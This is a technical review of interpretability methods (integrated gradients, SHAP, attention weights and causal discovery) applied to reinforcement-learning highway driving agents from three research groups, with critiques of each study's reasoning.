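In their other disagreement on lane changes, they expected the positions of surrounding cars to matter more as the ego vehicle drives faster, but found a negative correlation. They published no figure for it. If the agent disregards nearby cars at high speed, that is a serious fault. But cars also tend to drive fast when the road is fairly empty, and with fewer cars in the scene there are fewer credits to add up. The mask may also contribute, because it forbids changes into short gaps and so leaves the network less to learn about them. Comparing scenes with the same number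 of cars at similar distances would remove the effect of traffic density.

### Acceleration and braking

For the cruise-control agent, the engineers found a moderate correlation between the credit for the car's own acceleration and the acceleration the agent commands. They interpret this as the agent relying more on acceleration when it is higher. They consider this desirable but think the credits should have been larger.

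In the linear case, the signed credit is $w a$, where $a$ is the current acceleration, because the baseline acceleration is zero. In the sampled drives, $a$ and the command are closely related. Their mutual information is 1.658, the highest value in the thesis's list, which for two normally distributed quantities would mean a correlation above 0.9. The credit would then have the same correlation with the command, however small $w$ was. A moderate correlation between credit and command therefore doesn't show that the agent makes much use of its acceleration.

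The size of the credits suggests that it makes almost none. The credits range from 0 to about 0.014 in the draft's scatter plot. A credit of 0.014 corresponds to 0.035 metres per second squared on the action scale described earlier, and is less than half the minimum of 0.03 in the engineers' t-test. The credits for other cars' positions reach about 0.5, or 1.25 metres per second squared.

Engineers may have been wrong to expect larger credits for acceleration. A driver needs to know the current acceleration to avoid jerk, but this agent's reward hardly penalises jerk, so a policy trained on it has little to gain from that input. A jerk of 3 metres per second cubed reduces the reward by 0.0003 per step, while driving at the speed limit adds 0.07.

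The engineers also saw at least three patterns in this plot, which they attribute to factors they had not analysed. They note that separating these would require deliberately chosen test scenes instead of random traffic. Absolute values alone could account for two of the patterns, one for braking and one for accelerating.

Also as expected, the positions of other cars get slightly more credit when the agent brakes. This follows partly from completeness. On the thesis's action scale, an output of 0.4 means zero acceleration. If the agent holds its speed on the empty baseline road, the credits must add up to −1.4 in a scene with the hardest braking (an output of −1), but only to about 0.1 at the strongest acceleration in the plot (about 0.5). Some inputs must therefore get larger credits under braking, and other cars are the obvious candidates because they are usually the reason to brake. The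 finding is still informative because the credit could have gone to the other cars' speeds instead of their positions.

The draft reported this result without comment. After a reviewer asked whether the rule was reasonable, Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk added that it was desired and justified, because the intensity of braking should depend on how quickly another car's position changes relative to the ego vehicle. But that rate of change is a relative speed, which the agent receives as a separate input, so their argument would have justified a larger credit for speed at least as well.

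The thesis reports mutual information of 0.621 between the agent's action and the credit for other cars' accelerations, compared with 0.196 for the credit for their positions. This difference would fit a driver who reacts early when the car ahead starts to brake, but the engineers don't discuss it.

### The expected link between distance and speed

The engineers tested their expectations most clearly on following distance. They assumed that a driver considers the distance to the car ahead relative to the current speed, since a 30-metre gap that is ample at walking pace is far too short at 30 metres per second. They therefore expected the ego vehicle's speed to correlate strongly with the credit for other cars' positions, but they found only a weak correlation.

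A simple policy shows why the prediction doesn't follow from the assumption. Let the commanded acceleration be

$$f(s, v) = k\,(s - 2v)$$

where $s$ is the distance to the car ahead in metres, $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $k$ is a positive constant. This policy aims for a two-second gap, so it compares distance with speed in every decision. Its credit for distance is $k(s - s')$, where $s'$ is the baseline distance, and the formula doesn't contain the speed. If distances and speeds are unrelated in the sampled traffic, the correlation that the engineers looked for is zero.

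For a policy that ignores speed, $f(s) = ks$, the credit for distance is also $k(s - s')$. In traffic where the gap is always proportional to speed, this credit correlates perfectly with speed. The test would therefore pass this policy and fail the one that makes the comparison.

A list that gives each feature one credit doesn't describe how distance and speed interact. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic that a network uses. The weak correlation doesn't show whether the cruise-control agent considers distance in relation to speed. To find out, an engineer could keep the rest of a scene fixed, place the car ahead at several distances, and check whether the command responds differently at 15 and at 30 metres per second.

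### Two software faults

The analysis was more successful at exposing mistakes in the code. The engineers noticed in the scatter plots that the manoeuvre agent's sideways position ranged from −2 to 0 instead of −1 to 1, and they corrected the function that scales the agent's inputs.

A histogram of the inputs would have revealed this fault without any attributions. The constant shift may have done little harm to the driving, because a network can learn to compensate for it, but it could do more harm to the attributions. If someone had set the baseline's sideways position to 0 on the correct scale, every centred car would have differed from the baseline by a full unit.

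The second fault is a better argument for attribution. The credits for one group of inputs were missing in every sample. The engineers traced this to the code that concatenates the encoded parts of the scene into one list of numbers. The fault blocked gradients, so the network couldn't learn to use those inputs. The engineers call this a vanishing gradient problem, though that term usually describes gradients that shrink as they pass back through many layers. Pankiewicz says training went better after the repair but gives no figures.

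The reasoning behind the discovery is sound. Sarpong and Commey list an axiom for integrated gradients that a feature must get zero credit if the function doesn't depend on it. Zero credit in a single scene doesn't prove that the function ignores the feature, since the feature may equal its baseline value. But when a group of inputs varies over thousands of scenes and never gets credit, a broken connection is a likely cause.

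Comparing the sum of the credits with the change in output would have revealed more about the fault. The two would have matched if the code had dropped these inputs entirely, but not if it had passed their values forward and blocked only the gradients, because the inputs would then still have affected the agent's actions.

Sundararajan and colleagues had found a comparable fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical credit although they were bonded to different neighbours. The network treated these atoms alike because its design did not fully combine the information on atoms with the information on pairs of atoms. In both cases the engineers could confirm the cause by reading the design or the code, without having to decide what a good driver or a good chemist would pay attention to.

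It is unclear whether the published results come from the repaired agents. Pankiewicz writes that finding the scaling fault made it possible to run the experiments on a correct implementation. But the September 2022 draft already describes both faults, and its correlation tables are the same as those in his 2023 thesis, so the engineers either repaired the agents before that draft or never recalculated the tables.

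### What a mismatch can mean

Most of the disagreements are much harder to resolve than the faults in the code. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no practical test of attributions they could think of could separate errors in the network from errors in the attribution method. When attributions are compared with expert opinion, the experts may also be wrong. A credit that differs from what an engineer expected has four main explanations, each of which requires a different check.

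- **A bug.** The network may receive a wrongly scaled input or none at all. Plots of the raw inputs and a test of whether changing an input alters the output can find this without any theory of good driving.
- **A bad policy.** The agent may really neglect something it needs. This should show up on the road, for example as more near-collisions during fast lane changes if the agent neglects nearby cars at high speed.
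- **A wrong expectation.** The agent may drive well in a way that the experts did not foresee, or their reasoning about the reward may be mistaken, as it perhaps was for acceleration.
- **An artefact.** The baseline, the sampled traffic or the way of adding up credits may have produced the result. Recalculating the credits with another baseline is a quick first test.

The engineers, Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk, give two possible explanations for an agent that scores well on driving measures but whose attributions look odd. Either the measures are badly defined, or the model has found relations that are correct but not obvious to people. They don't mention that the attributions themselves could be misleading. They do acknowledge that knowing which inputs an agent bases its decisions on doesn't explain why it makes those decisions.

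One reviewer questioned the quality of the engineers' expectations, wanted more experts, and asked what the engineers would do if human knowledge was faulty. The reviewer also suggested that drivers might learn new styles from the agent. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk agreed that the method requires strong expertise. They knew that reinforcement learning agents sometimes outperform human knowledge, but had not noticed this in their own agents. They had considered eye tracking but put it off. They regarded driving situations where the usual rules are reversed as isolated cases to examine one by one.

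The engineers' remark that they had not noticed superior behaviour is not very reassuring, because an agent that had found a better strategy would look the same in their tables as one with a fault. Their draft contained only one disagreement with expectations, the weak link between distance and speed. They added the example of other cars' positions in lane changes only after the reviewer asked whether any values in the tables were surprising.

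The cause of a mismatch matters because the engineers propose to change the agent based on the results. If the analysis showed that an agent ignored other vehicles, they would add a reward term based on the time to collision, or redesign the part of the network that processes those vehicles. Either change would require training a new agent for millions of steps. If the mismatch came from the baseline, the analysis could show the same mismatch for the new agent.

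## Attention and SHAP values in a lane-changing agent from Genoa

The Aptiv engineers added up the credits of all surrounding vehicles, so their results can't show which car mattered. At the University of Genoa, Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues computed separate SHAP values for each car in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations* (2023), which studies an agent that changes lanes in HighwayEnv. They found that the agent's actions usually depended most on the distance to the second-closest car. The agent's network also has an attention layer that gives every car a weight, and nearer cars tended to get the largest weights. The group concluded that the agent anticipates, attending to its surroundings but basing its decisions on a wider horizon.

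### The agent and its traffic

Lazzaroni's doctoral thesis, *The Facets of Edge AI in Automotive* (2024), describes the driving environment. The road has three lanes and 15 other cars, fewer of both than in HighwayEnv's default scenario. An episode lasts 80 seconds, and the agent makes one decision per second. The ego vehicle drives at 20, 25 or 30 metres per second. The other cars average about 22 and follow fixed rules, one for keeping their distance and one for changing lanes.

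The agent is a deep Q-network, so it outputs a predicted return for each of the five actions. It earns up to 1 per second for speed and loses 2 if it crashes, which ends the episode. The group dropped the usual reward for keeping right.

The agent's input is HighwayEnv's usual table, but with eight vehicles instead of five and two extra columns for the cosine and sine of the heading. That makes 56 numbers if the ego vehicle is one of the eight, as in the standard table. The ego vehicle is labelled v0, the closest other car v1, the next closest v2, and so on. Because the labels depend on distance, a car can be v3 one second and v2 the next.

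Agents did best after 400 to 1,200 episodes of training, then got worse and did not recover even after 35,000. The agent the group analysed had a success rate of 89 per cent and covered 2.3 kilometres per episode on average.

### How the attention layer works

The architecture comes from *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (Leurent and Mercat, 2019). Leurent and Mercat wanted a network that accepts any number of cars and gives the same output whatever order the cars are listed in. An ordinary fully connected network does neither. It treats a familiar scene as a new one if the cars are listed in a different order, according to the Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* for HighwayEnv, the simulator Leurent wrote.

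The first layer encodes each car separately, with the same weights for all of them. From the ego vehicle's encoding, the attention layer computes a vector called the *query*, $q_0$. From every car's encoding, the ego vehicle's included, it computes a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $u_i$. The attention weight of car $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_0 \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(q_0 \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

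where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer outputs the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i u_i$, and the network adds this to the ego vehicle's encoding before the final layers turn the result into predicted returns. Listing the cars in a different order changes the order of the terms in the sum but not the sum itself.

If three cars have scaled similarities of 2, 1 and 0 to the query, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors were single numbers, 1 for the first car and 4 for the second, the first car would add 0.67 to the sum and the second would add 0.98. So the car with the most attention may not contribute the most, and its weight doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the predicted return of an action.

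Leurent and Mercat tested the design at a simulated four-way crossing with up to 15 vehicles and compared it with two other networks of about the same size. They trained each network 120 times. The fully connected network learned to accelerate and often crashed, while a network that received the scene as a grid waited until the crossing was completely clear. The attention network learned to use gaps in the traffic and collected the most reward. Its weights also looked sensible. They tended to rise as a car approached, and in one example the weight of an oncoming car dropped as soon as its heading showed that it was turning off. Leurent and Mercat used two attention layers side by side, one that attended to the left and one that attended to the front and right. The Genoa group used a single layer because highway traffic all moves in the same direction.

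### One score per vehicle

To compute the SHAP values, the group gave the Deep SHAP software the trained network and 1,600 background frames from 20 training episodes. They looked mainly at the credits for the predicted return of the agent's chosen action.

Attention gives one number per car, but SHAP gives seven. To compare them, Lazzaroni defines a car's SHAP value as that of its highest-scoring feature:

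$$\text{SHAP}(V) = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{features of } V} \phi_i$$

The *max attention vehicle* is the car with the largest attention weight in a frame, and the *max SHAP vehicle* is the car with the largest value in this formula. Either can be the ego vehicle.

As printed, the formula selects the largest signed credit, not the largest absolute one. Suppose the closest car's distance lowers the predicted return by 3, its other features have no effect, and the second car's distance raises the return by 1. The second car becomes the max SHAP vehicle, although the closest car changed the prediction three times as much. A car can therefore be selected only if it raises the predicted return relative to the average.

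*Designing an Interpretability Analysis Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL) Agents* (Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2023) describes three displays that the group built next. The *episode view* plots actions, lanes and both max vehicles along a timeline. The *frame view* shows the whole input table for one second, coloured by SHAP value and attention. The *aggregated view* collects statistics and maps over many episodes. The group calls this, to its knowledge, the first in-depth explainability analysis, including statistics, of such a driving system, though Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk had published theirs the year before.

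### Episode 40

Lazzaroni's main example is episode 40. The ego vehicle starts in the right lane, moves to the left lane at about frame 24, and returns shortly after frame 30, after passing two cars. It repeats this twice and ends in the centre lane.

In frames 39 and 40 the agent chose FASTER, which had no effect because it was already at top speed. Attention was spread over several cars roughly according to distance, with more weight on those in the ego vehicle's lane. The SHAP values were concentrated on the longitudinal distances of v2 and v3. In frame 39 attention peaked on v1 and SHAP on v2. A second later both peaked on v2, because v1 was in another lane.

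The SHAP values in the two frames add up to 13.0 and 11.3, so the predicted return of FASTER was above its average over the background frames by those amounts. Lazzaroni suggests there was plenty of room ahead.

The vehicle with the highest SHAP value was never v1 in the episode. It was the ego vehicle only in frames 22 and 59, both around an overtaking manoeuvre, when lane position mattered most. Attention moved to the next car when the ego vehicle drew level with the closest one. The highest SHAP value usually moved to a car further ahead before that, the pattern that most suggests planning.

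### All the episodes together

The group ran 150 test episodes for the aggregated view and excluded the unsuccessful ones so that bad driving would not distort the interpretation. The map of top features covers 9,040 samples, which is exactly 113 episodes of 80 frames. That is 75 per cent of the 150 episodes, but the reported success rate is 89 per cent, and Lazzaroni doesn't explain the difference. Without the failed episodes, the statistics also can't show what the agent relied on before it crashed, which is probably the first thing a safety engineer would ask.

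| | Max attention vehicle | Max SHAP vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rank | v2 and v1 | v2, sometimes v0, v3 or v4 |
| Mean distance (standard deviation) | 31.8 m (15.2 m) | 47.9 m (25.0 m) |
| In the ego vehicle's lane | 61% | 46% |

The distances and lane shares exclude frames where the ego vehicle ranked highest. The same car ranked highest for both attention and SHAP in only 27 per cent of frames, and unrelated measures could agree about as often. For example, if attention peaked on v2 in 40 per cent of frames and SHAP in 65 per cent, both would peak on v2 in 26 per cent of frames by chance alone.

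A car's longitudinal distance was the top feature in 76 per cent of samples, lateral position in 15 per cent and heading in 9 per cent. Speed hardly ever came first. Lazzaroni convincingly explains that speeds rarely differed much from the background average, because the ego vehicle nearly always drove at 30 metres per second and the others at about 22.

The heatmaps divide the road around the ego vehicle into cells one lane wide and 5 metres long. One pair shows how often a car in each cell was the max attention or max SHAP vehicle, and the other shows these counts divided by the traffic in the cell. The second pair is more informative because a cell can score highly in the first just by having many cars pass through it. After this correction, attention still went consistently to cars in the three or four cells directly ahead, up to about 20 metres. The max SHAP vehicles were further ahead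 and more spread across the lanes. Lazzaroni concludes that the reference for a decision is usually the ego vehicle's own lane or a car in the lane it is about to use.

Many of the agent's decisions had no effect on the car. The agent chose FASTER in 60 per cent of frames, but the car sped up in only 6 per cent, because it was at top speed 85 per cent of the time. It chose RIGHT in 21 per cent of frames and moved right in 9 per cent. At top speed, FASTER and IDLE do the same thing, so small errors in the predicted returns are enough to determine which one the agent chooses. The car changed lanes in 18 per cent of frames, so the averages mostly describe driving straight on at full speed. Computing them for lane changes alone would have been a better test of what guides those manoeuvres.

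### Does the agent look further ahead?

Bellotti and colleagues attribute the gap between attention and SHAP to the network's structure, in which the first layers handle attention and the deeper ones make the decision. This is a little misleading, because the deeper layers receive one combined vector and have no separate access to the cars. A distant car can influence them only through the attention layer. It can do so even with a small attention weight if its value vector is large or if it changes the weights of the other cars. SHAP measures an input's effect on the whole network, including the attention layer, so the two measures can disagree even if the deeper layers do nothing to increase the influence of distant cars.

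SHAP might also highlight distant cars for more ordinary reasons. One is that the group explained the agent's predictions of return, not its behaviour, in the terms of Beechey and colleagues. A second of driving adds at most 1 to the return and a crash carries a penalty of 2, so a prediction 13.0 above average has to cover at least eleven seconds, if the network's estimates are realistic. The ego vehicle gains about 8 metres on the other cars every second, so it reaches a car 31.8 metres ahead in four seconds and one 47.9 metres ahead in six. Both cars affect the return over that period whatever the agent does now, and a forecast that left out the further one would be poor.

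To explain the choice, the group would have needed credits for the difference between two actions, such as LEFT and FASTER, so that anything raising both equally cancels out. *ReShap* includes an extreme case from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where one agent took the same action throughout a run and its SHAP values were negligible. The Genoa agent's credits, however, can be large even in a stretch where it chooses only FASTER.

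The order of the rows is another possible, indirect cause. The network gives the same output for any order of the cars, but Deep SHAP compares each row with that row's own average in the background data, and HighwayEnv sorts the rows by distance. Suppose a network's predicted return rises by 0.1 for every metre of distance to any car, whether the car is near or far. If its three rows average 15, 40 and 65 metres when sorted, they all average 40 when shuffled, which HighwayEnv offers as an option.

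| Car | Distance now | Credit, rows sorted | Credit, rows shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 10 m | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Second-closest | 55 m | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Third-closest | 65 m | 0 | +2.5 |

For the same network and scene, shuffling the rows changes which car ranks first. With sorted rows, the second-closest car ranks first, as in the Genoa study. With shuffled rows, the third-closest car ranks first by signed credit and the closest by absolute credit.

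Sorting the cars by distance could, in general, give the middle rows higher SHAP values. If cars were scattered at random along the road, the distance to the second-closest would vary about 1.4 times as much as the distance to the closest, and the distance to the third about 1.7 times as much. Inputs that vary more tend to get larger SHAP values. This stops far down the table because the simulator caps the distances. In an example table in the Farama Foundation's *Observations*, five of the nine other cars are at the cap of 100 metres. A row that is always at the cap equals its background average, so its SHAP value is zero. This would leave v2, v3 and perhaps v4 with the highest SHAP values, which is roughly what the group found.

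Sorting and signed credits together could produce the early jumps in episode 40. As the ego vehicle closes in on v2, the distance to v2 falls below the average for its row. If a larger distance raises the predicted return, the credit turns negative, and a car further ahead ranks first well before the ego vehicle draws level with v2.

The closest car in the table, v1, may also hardly matter any more. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.road* ranks cars by absolute distance along the lane and, with the default settings, lists a car until it is more than two car lengths behind. If the Genoa group's version did the same, v1 was sometimes a car that the ego vehicle had just passed. Lazzaroni makes a similar point about cars that the agent is already overtaking. This is a good reason for v1 to get little credit, but it has more to do with how the cars are ranked than with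 the agent's foresight.

The agent may still be anticipating. It drives 8 metres per second faster than the traffic and decides once per second, so it has to start some lane changes early, and its clean double overtakes suggest that it does. But the 16-metre gap in distance between the two measures isn't good evidence of anticipation. Shuffling the background rows and using absolute credits for the difference between two actions would make the comparison fairer, and this wouldn't take much work because the group published its code.

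### The last two cars

Near the end of some episodes, the agent failed to overtake the last two cars. In frames 73 to 75 of episode 40, the ego vehicle was in the centre lane with no car ahead and one car in each adjacent lane. It could have driven on at full speed, but it chose SLOWER in frames 73 and 75. It sped up in frame 78 and finished the episode below top speed.

The highest SHAP values in these frames belonged to the headings in three empty rows, which HighwayEnv fills with zeros when there are fewer cars than rows. On a straight road the cosine of a real car's heading is close to 1, so a zero there indicates an empty row. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the agent slowed because it had no reference vehicle ahead.

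The credits support this less than they seem to. The presence marker carries the same information as the cosine, 1 for a real car and 0 for an empty row, yet Lazzaroni reports that it counted strongly against the chosen action while the heading counted in favour. Credits for duplicate inputs can have opposite signs and largely cancel, as with the two equal speed limits in Liessner's study. The formula for the max SHAP vehicle keeps the positive credit and drops the negative one. Lazzaroni also found that the same headings favoured every action the agent did not choose, and took this as a sign of uncertainty. A feature that raises every predicted return can explain why the car slowed down only if it raises the return of SLOWER more than the others.

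Lack of practice is a simpler explanation, which Lazzaroni also mentions. The simulator's Farama Foundation code creates all the traffic at the start of an episode, so the road empties only for an agent that has passed nearly everyone. This agent rarely got that far in training. It may also have slowed because either neighbour could cut in. Adding a distant car to frame 73 would show whether the missing reference matters, and removing one of the neighbours would show whether their presence matters. Whatever the cause, the group found a real weakness. The odd attributions led them to look at the frames closely, though the slowing itself was visible in the plot of speed and actions.

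### Later work

No SHAP study of a HighwayEnv agent from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison, so the findings come from one trained agent. Other training runs might give different results. The analysed agent spent 45 per cent of its time in the right lane although the reward favoured no lane, and Lazzaroni mentions cases where the preference was for the left.

The closest recent study, *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, uses a different simulator and explains braking. It trains a simpler model to imitate each braking policy and computes SHAP values for the imitation on up to 3,000 recorded states. Most of these states involve no braking, so it repeats the analysis on the states where the car brakes and on those where the car is on course to reach something ahead. It also compares two simulated towns and several policies. It doesn't test the Genoa finding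 about the second-closest car, but a similar separate analysis of the states where the agent changes lanes would have helped the Genoa study.

Attention networks for HighwayEnv have become harder to interpret. *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a design that trades some interpretability for better driving. It compresses the features of the surrounding cars before the attention step, which makes it harder to extract a weight for each car. An engineer could still compute SHAP values for such a network, but would have no simple attention map to compare them with.

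## Attention heads and causal tests in an agent from Michigan

The Genoa agent computed one set of attention weights per decision. An attention layer can also compute several sets in parallel, using units called *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values. Wan, Li and Kusari (2024) describe a two-head agent they trained at the University of Michigan in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*. They report that the first head's weights encode the positions of the neighbouring cars, while the second head focuses on the car ahead. They then ran a causal-discovery algorithm on the weights and concluded that the agent's action depends on the vehicles in the lane it is moving into.

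### The agent and its reward

The agent drives in HighwayEnv on a straight three-lane road and outputs two continuous actions, throttle and steering angle. Its input has seven rows with HighwayEnv's five standard columns. The rows are ordered by role instead of distance: the ego vehicle, then the leader and follower in its own lane, the left lane and the right lane. The left leader is always in the same row, so its weight is easier to follow over time than that of v1 or v2 in the Genoa study. But the roles shift when the ego vehicle changes lanes. If it moves left, for example, the left leader becomes its own-lane leader.

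The reward is zero if the time to collision is below 0.2 seconds or the speed is below 20 metres per second. Otherwise it is

$$r = w_v e^{-(v - v_{\text{des}})^2/1000} + w_y e^{-(y - y_{\text{des}})^2/30} + w_a e^{-9\delta^2} + w_x e^{-(d - d_{\text{safe}})^2/(10\,d_{\text{safe}})}$$

where $v$ is speed, $y$ is sideways position, $\delta$ is the steering command and $d$ is the distance to the leader. (The desired lane centre, $y_{\text{des}}$, comes from the paper's first version, *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024), since the later one has a misprint there.) Driving 10 metres per second below the desired speed costs less than 10 per cent of the speed term. With a safe distance of 30 metres, a gap of 20 costs 28 per cent of the distance term.

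The formula defines the distance term only below the safe distance. If the term is zero above that distance, the agent gets more reward for driving just inside the safe distance than for staying outside it. Either way, the leader is the only other vehicle with its own reward term, so it is unsurprising that an attention head concentrates on the leader.

Wan and colleagues first trained an ordinary fully connected network with PPO. They then trained attention networks to copy its actions and value estimates, and continued training those networks with PPO. Of the versions with one, two and four heads, the two-head version collected the most reward over three million steps.

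In 100 test episodes, the attention networks generally came within one second of a collision more often than the fully connected network. The two-head attention network drove the furthest without crashing and was more cautious than the other two, so Wan and colleagues chose it for the analysis.

### What the heads attend to

In describing their method, Wan and colleagues say the agent should attend to the closest vehicles and to any vehicle in direct conflict with the ego vehicle's future path. This is a reasonable description of careful driving, but it is an easy test to pass because the agent receives only six neighbours, and during a lane change most of them are either close or in the way.

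To check the part about distance, they took the ten seconds before each lane change and plotted the weight of the leader in the target lane against its distance. The weight was higher when that car was closer, as they expected. It also varied more at short distances, which they attribute to stronger interaction between the two cars. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine the weight. They describe these patterns from histograms and give no correlation coefficients.

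To examine conflict, the researchers followed one lane change from the right lane to the middle. The left leader's weight rose in both heads as the ego vehicle prepared to move and peaked during the change, while the weight of the leader in the original lane fell. They attribute the rise to the need to find a gap, and the fall to the lane change having no direct effect on the old leader.

The old leader's weight may have fallen only because another row's weight rose, since the weights in each head must add up to 1. If the old leader has a scaled similarity of 1 to the query and the other six rows have 0, the old leader's weight is 0.31. If the left leader's similarity then rises to 3 and nothing else changes, the left leader's weight goes from 0.11 to 0.72 and the old leader's drops to 0.10. A plot would show attention moving away from the old leader even though its similarity to the query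 had not changed.

This lane change also fits badly with the paper's summary, which says the second head focuses exclusively on the leader, because the left leader's weight rose in that head too. The plot covers only the three leaders, though the car most likely to conflict with a lane change is often the follower in the target lane, which has to brake if the ego vehicle cuts in.

Even if the heads had clearly separate roles, that would not show how much each one affects the agent's actions. A further layer combines their outputs and could give the second head's output almost no influence on throttle and steering. As in the Genoa study, all the findings come from one trained network.

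### The dispute over attention as explanation

Wan and colleagues take a high attention weight to mean that an input is important and decisive for the policy. They acknowledge in one sentence that researchers disagree about this. The dispute began with networks that classify text, where attention assigns a weight to each word.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently in their experiments. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

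To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained networks. In one negative review, the network gave the word "waste" a high weight. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They conclude that people should not cite the highlighted words as responsible for the prediction.

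Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each review, breaks that connection and shows only that the final layer is flexible. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose several tests, two of which would be easy to adapt to driving. One sets all the attention weights equal and retrains the network. On news articles, this reduced the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they conclude that attention can't explain a network that doesn't need it. The drop was larger on hospital records of diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

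The other test gives the trained attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the original network. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network trained to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. The imitating network's weights mostly lacked this information, although they did just as well on one of the four datasets.

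The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the weak correlations with other importance measures convincing. They also trained whole networks that had very different attention weights from the originals but predicted about as well, and they advise caution to anyone who wants one true account of a network from its attention. In their view, whether attention explains a network depends on whether an explanation has to be *plausible* (convincing to people) or *faithful* (true to how the network reaches its output).

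The Michigan results are evidence of plausibility. Wan and colleagues didn't compare the attention weights with gradients, try alternative weights or retrain with equal ones. The closest they came to an equal-weights test was a fully connected network, which drove about as well as the attention agent and more safely. That suggests the task doesn't require attention, but because the network has a different structure, its results can't show whether the attention agent relies on its weights.

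Attention could be more informative here than in the text classifiers. Most of those networks mixed information from neighbouring words before the attention layer, so a word's weight partly reflected other words. The Michigan network encodes each car separately. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that also kept words separate, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. However, the driving agent has more complex layers after attention, and in the similar Genoa network, attention and SHAP usually picked different cars.

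Many other combinations of attention weights would almost certainly produce the same throttle and steering in the Michigan agent too. Each of its two heads has seven weights that add up to 1, so twelve numbers are free to vary, and they feed into only two outputs. Nobody has measured how far the weights can change without altering those outputs, for example whether the leader's weight could fall to zero.

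Later work has mostly tried to improve on raw weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites a test in which Serrano and Smith removed words until the prediction flipped. Weights combined with their gradients predicted the important words better than weights alone. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (Zhu, Wulff and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for a network that predicts driving actions from images. The method multiplies each weight by the size of its value vector and also uses gradients. It ranked pixels by importance better than the other attention-based methods they tried.

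*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) examines whether the reward predictably shapes attention. In agents trained on recorded traffic from Waymo, it finds that the content of the reward directly affects how much attention parts of the scene normally get. The same approach would suit the Michigan agent. If the second head still concentrated on the leader after retraining without the distance term, that term would not be the reason.

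### From attention weights to causal graphs

Wan and colleagues accept that attention doesn't reveal why a network produces an output, so they use causal discovery to explain the driving agent's outputs. Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues at Intel developed the method in *CLEAR* (2022) for systems that recommend films.

1. Sort the lane changes into four types by direction and starting lane, and collect the attention weights from the ten seconds before each change.
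2. Put the weights in a matrix $A$, compute $K = AA^{\top}$, and convert it to correlations between vehicles, $\rho_{ij} = K_{ij}/\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$.
3. Start with a graph that connects every pair of vehicles. Remove the connection between two vehicles if their correlation disappears once other vehicles are taken into account.
4. Apply a set of rules to work out the direction of the remaining connections where possible.

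The third step uses partial correlation. For two vehicles $i$ and $j$ and a third vehicle $k$, it is

$$\rho_{ij \mid k} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{ik}\,\rho_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{ik}^2)(1 - \rho_{jk}^2)}}$$

If $i$ and $j$ each have a correlation of 0.8 with $k$ and 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation given $k$ is zero, and the algorithm removes the connection between them. *Iterative Causal Discovery in the Possible Presence of Latent Confounders* (Rohekar, Nisimov and colleagues, 2021) describes the search, which conditions on small sets of other variables first and then on larger ones. It allows for hidden common causes, but assumes that the absence of a causal connection shows up as statistical independence and that independence never arises from effects that happen to cancel.

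For left lane changes, the graphs connected the ego vehicle to the left leader and left follower. For right lane changes, the main connection was to the right leader. Wan and colleagues also found what they consider spurious connections between other vehicles, so they repeated the analysis with data from three moments: five seconds before the lane change, during it and five seconds after it. In these graphs, the leader and follower in the target lane at the moment of the change influenced the ego vehicle. The researchers conclude that these vehicles trigger the lane change.

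This conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because the agent's action isn't in the graphs. The variables are attention weights, one per vehicle, and the ego vehicle's variable is the weight the network gives to the ego vehicle's own row. An arrow from the left follower to the ego vehicle would at most mean that one weight affects another. The timing is also wrong, since an influence on the ego vehicle five seconds after a lane change can't have triggered the lane change.

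The formula for $K$ also doesn't suit this network. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, justify it for networks in which every input attends to every other, so that $A$ has one row per input. They also assume that training makes each input recoverable from its own output. In the Michigan agent, only the ego vehicle attends, so each head yields a single row of seven weights and $AA^{\top}$ is one number. Wan and colleagues presumably stacked the weights from many moments to get a correlation for each pair of vehicles.

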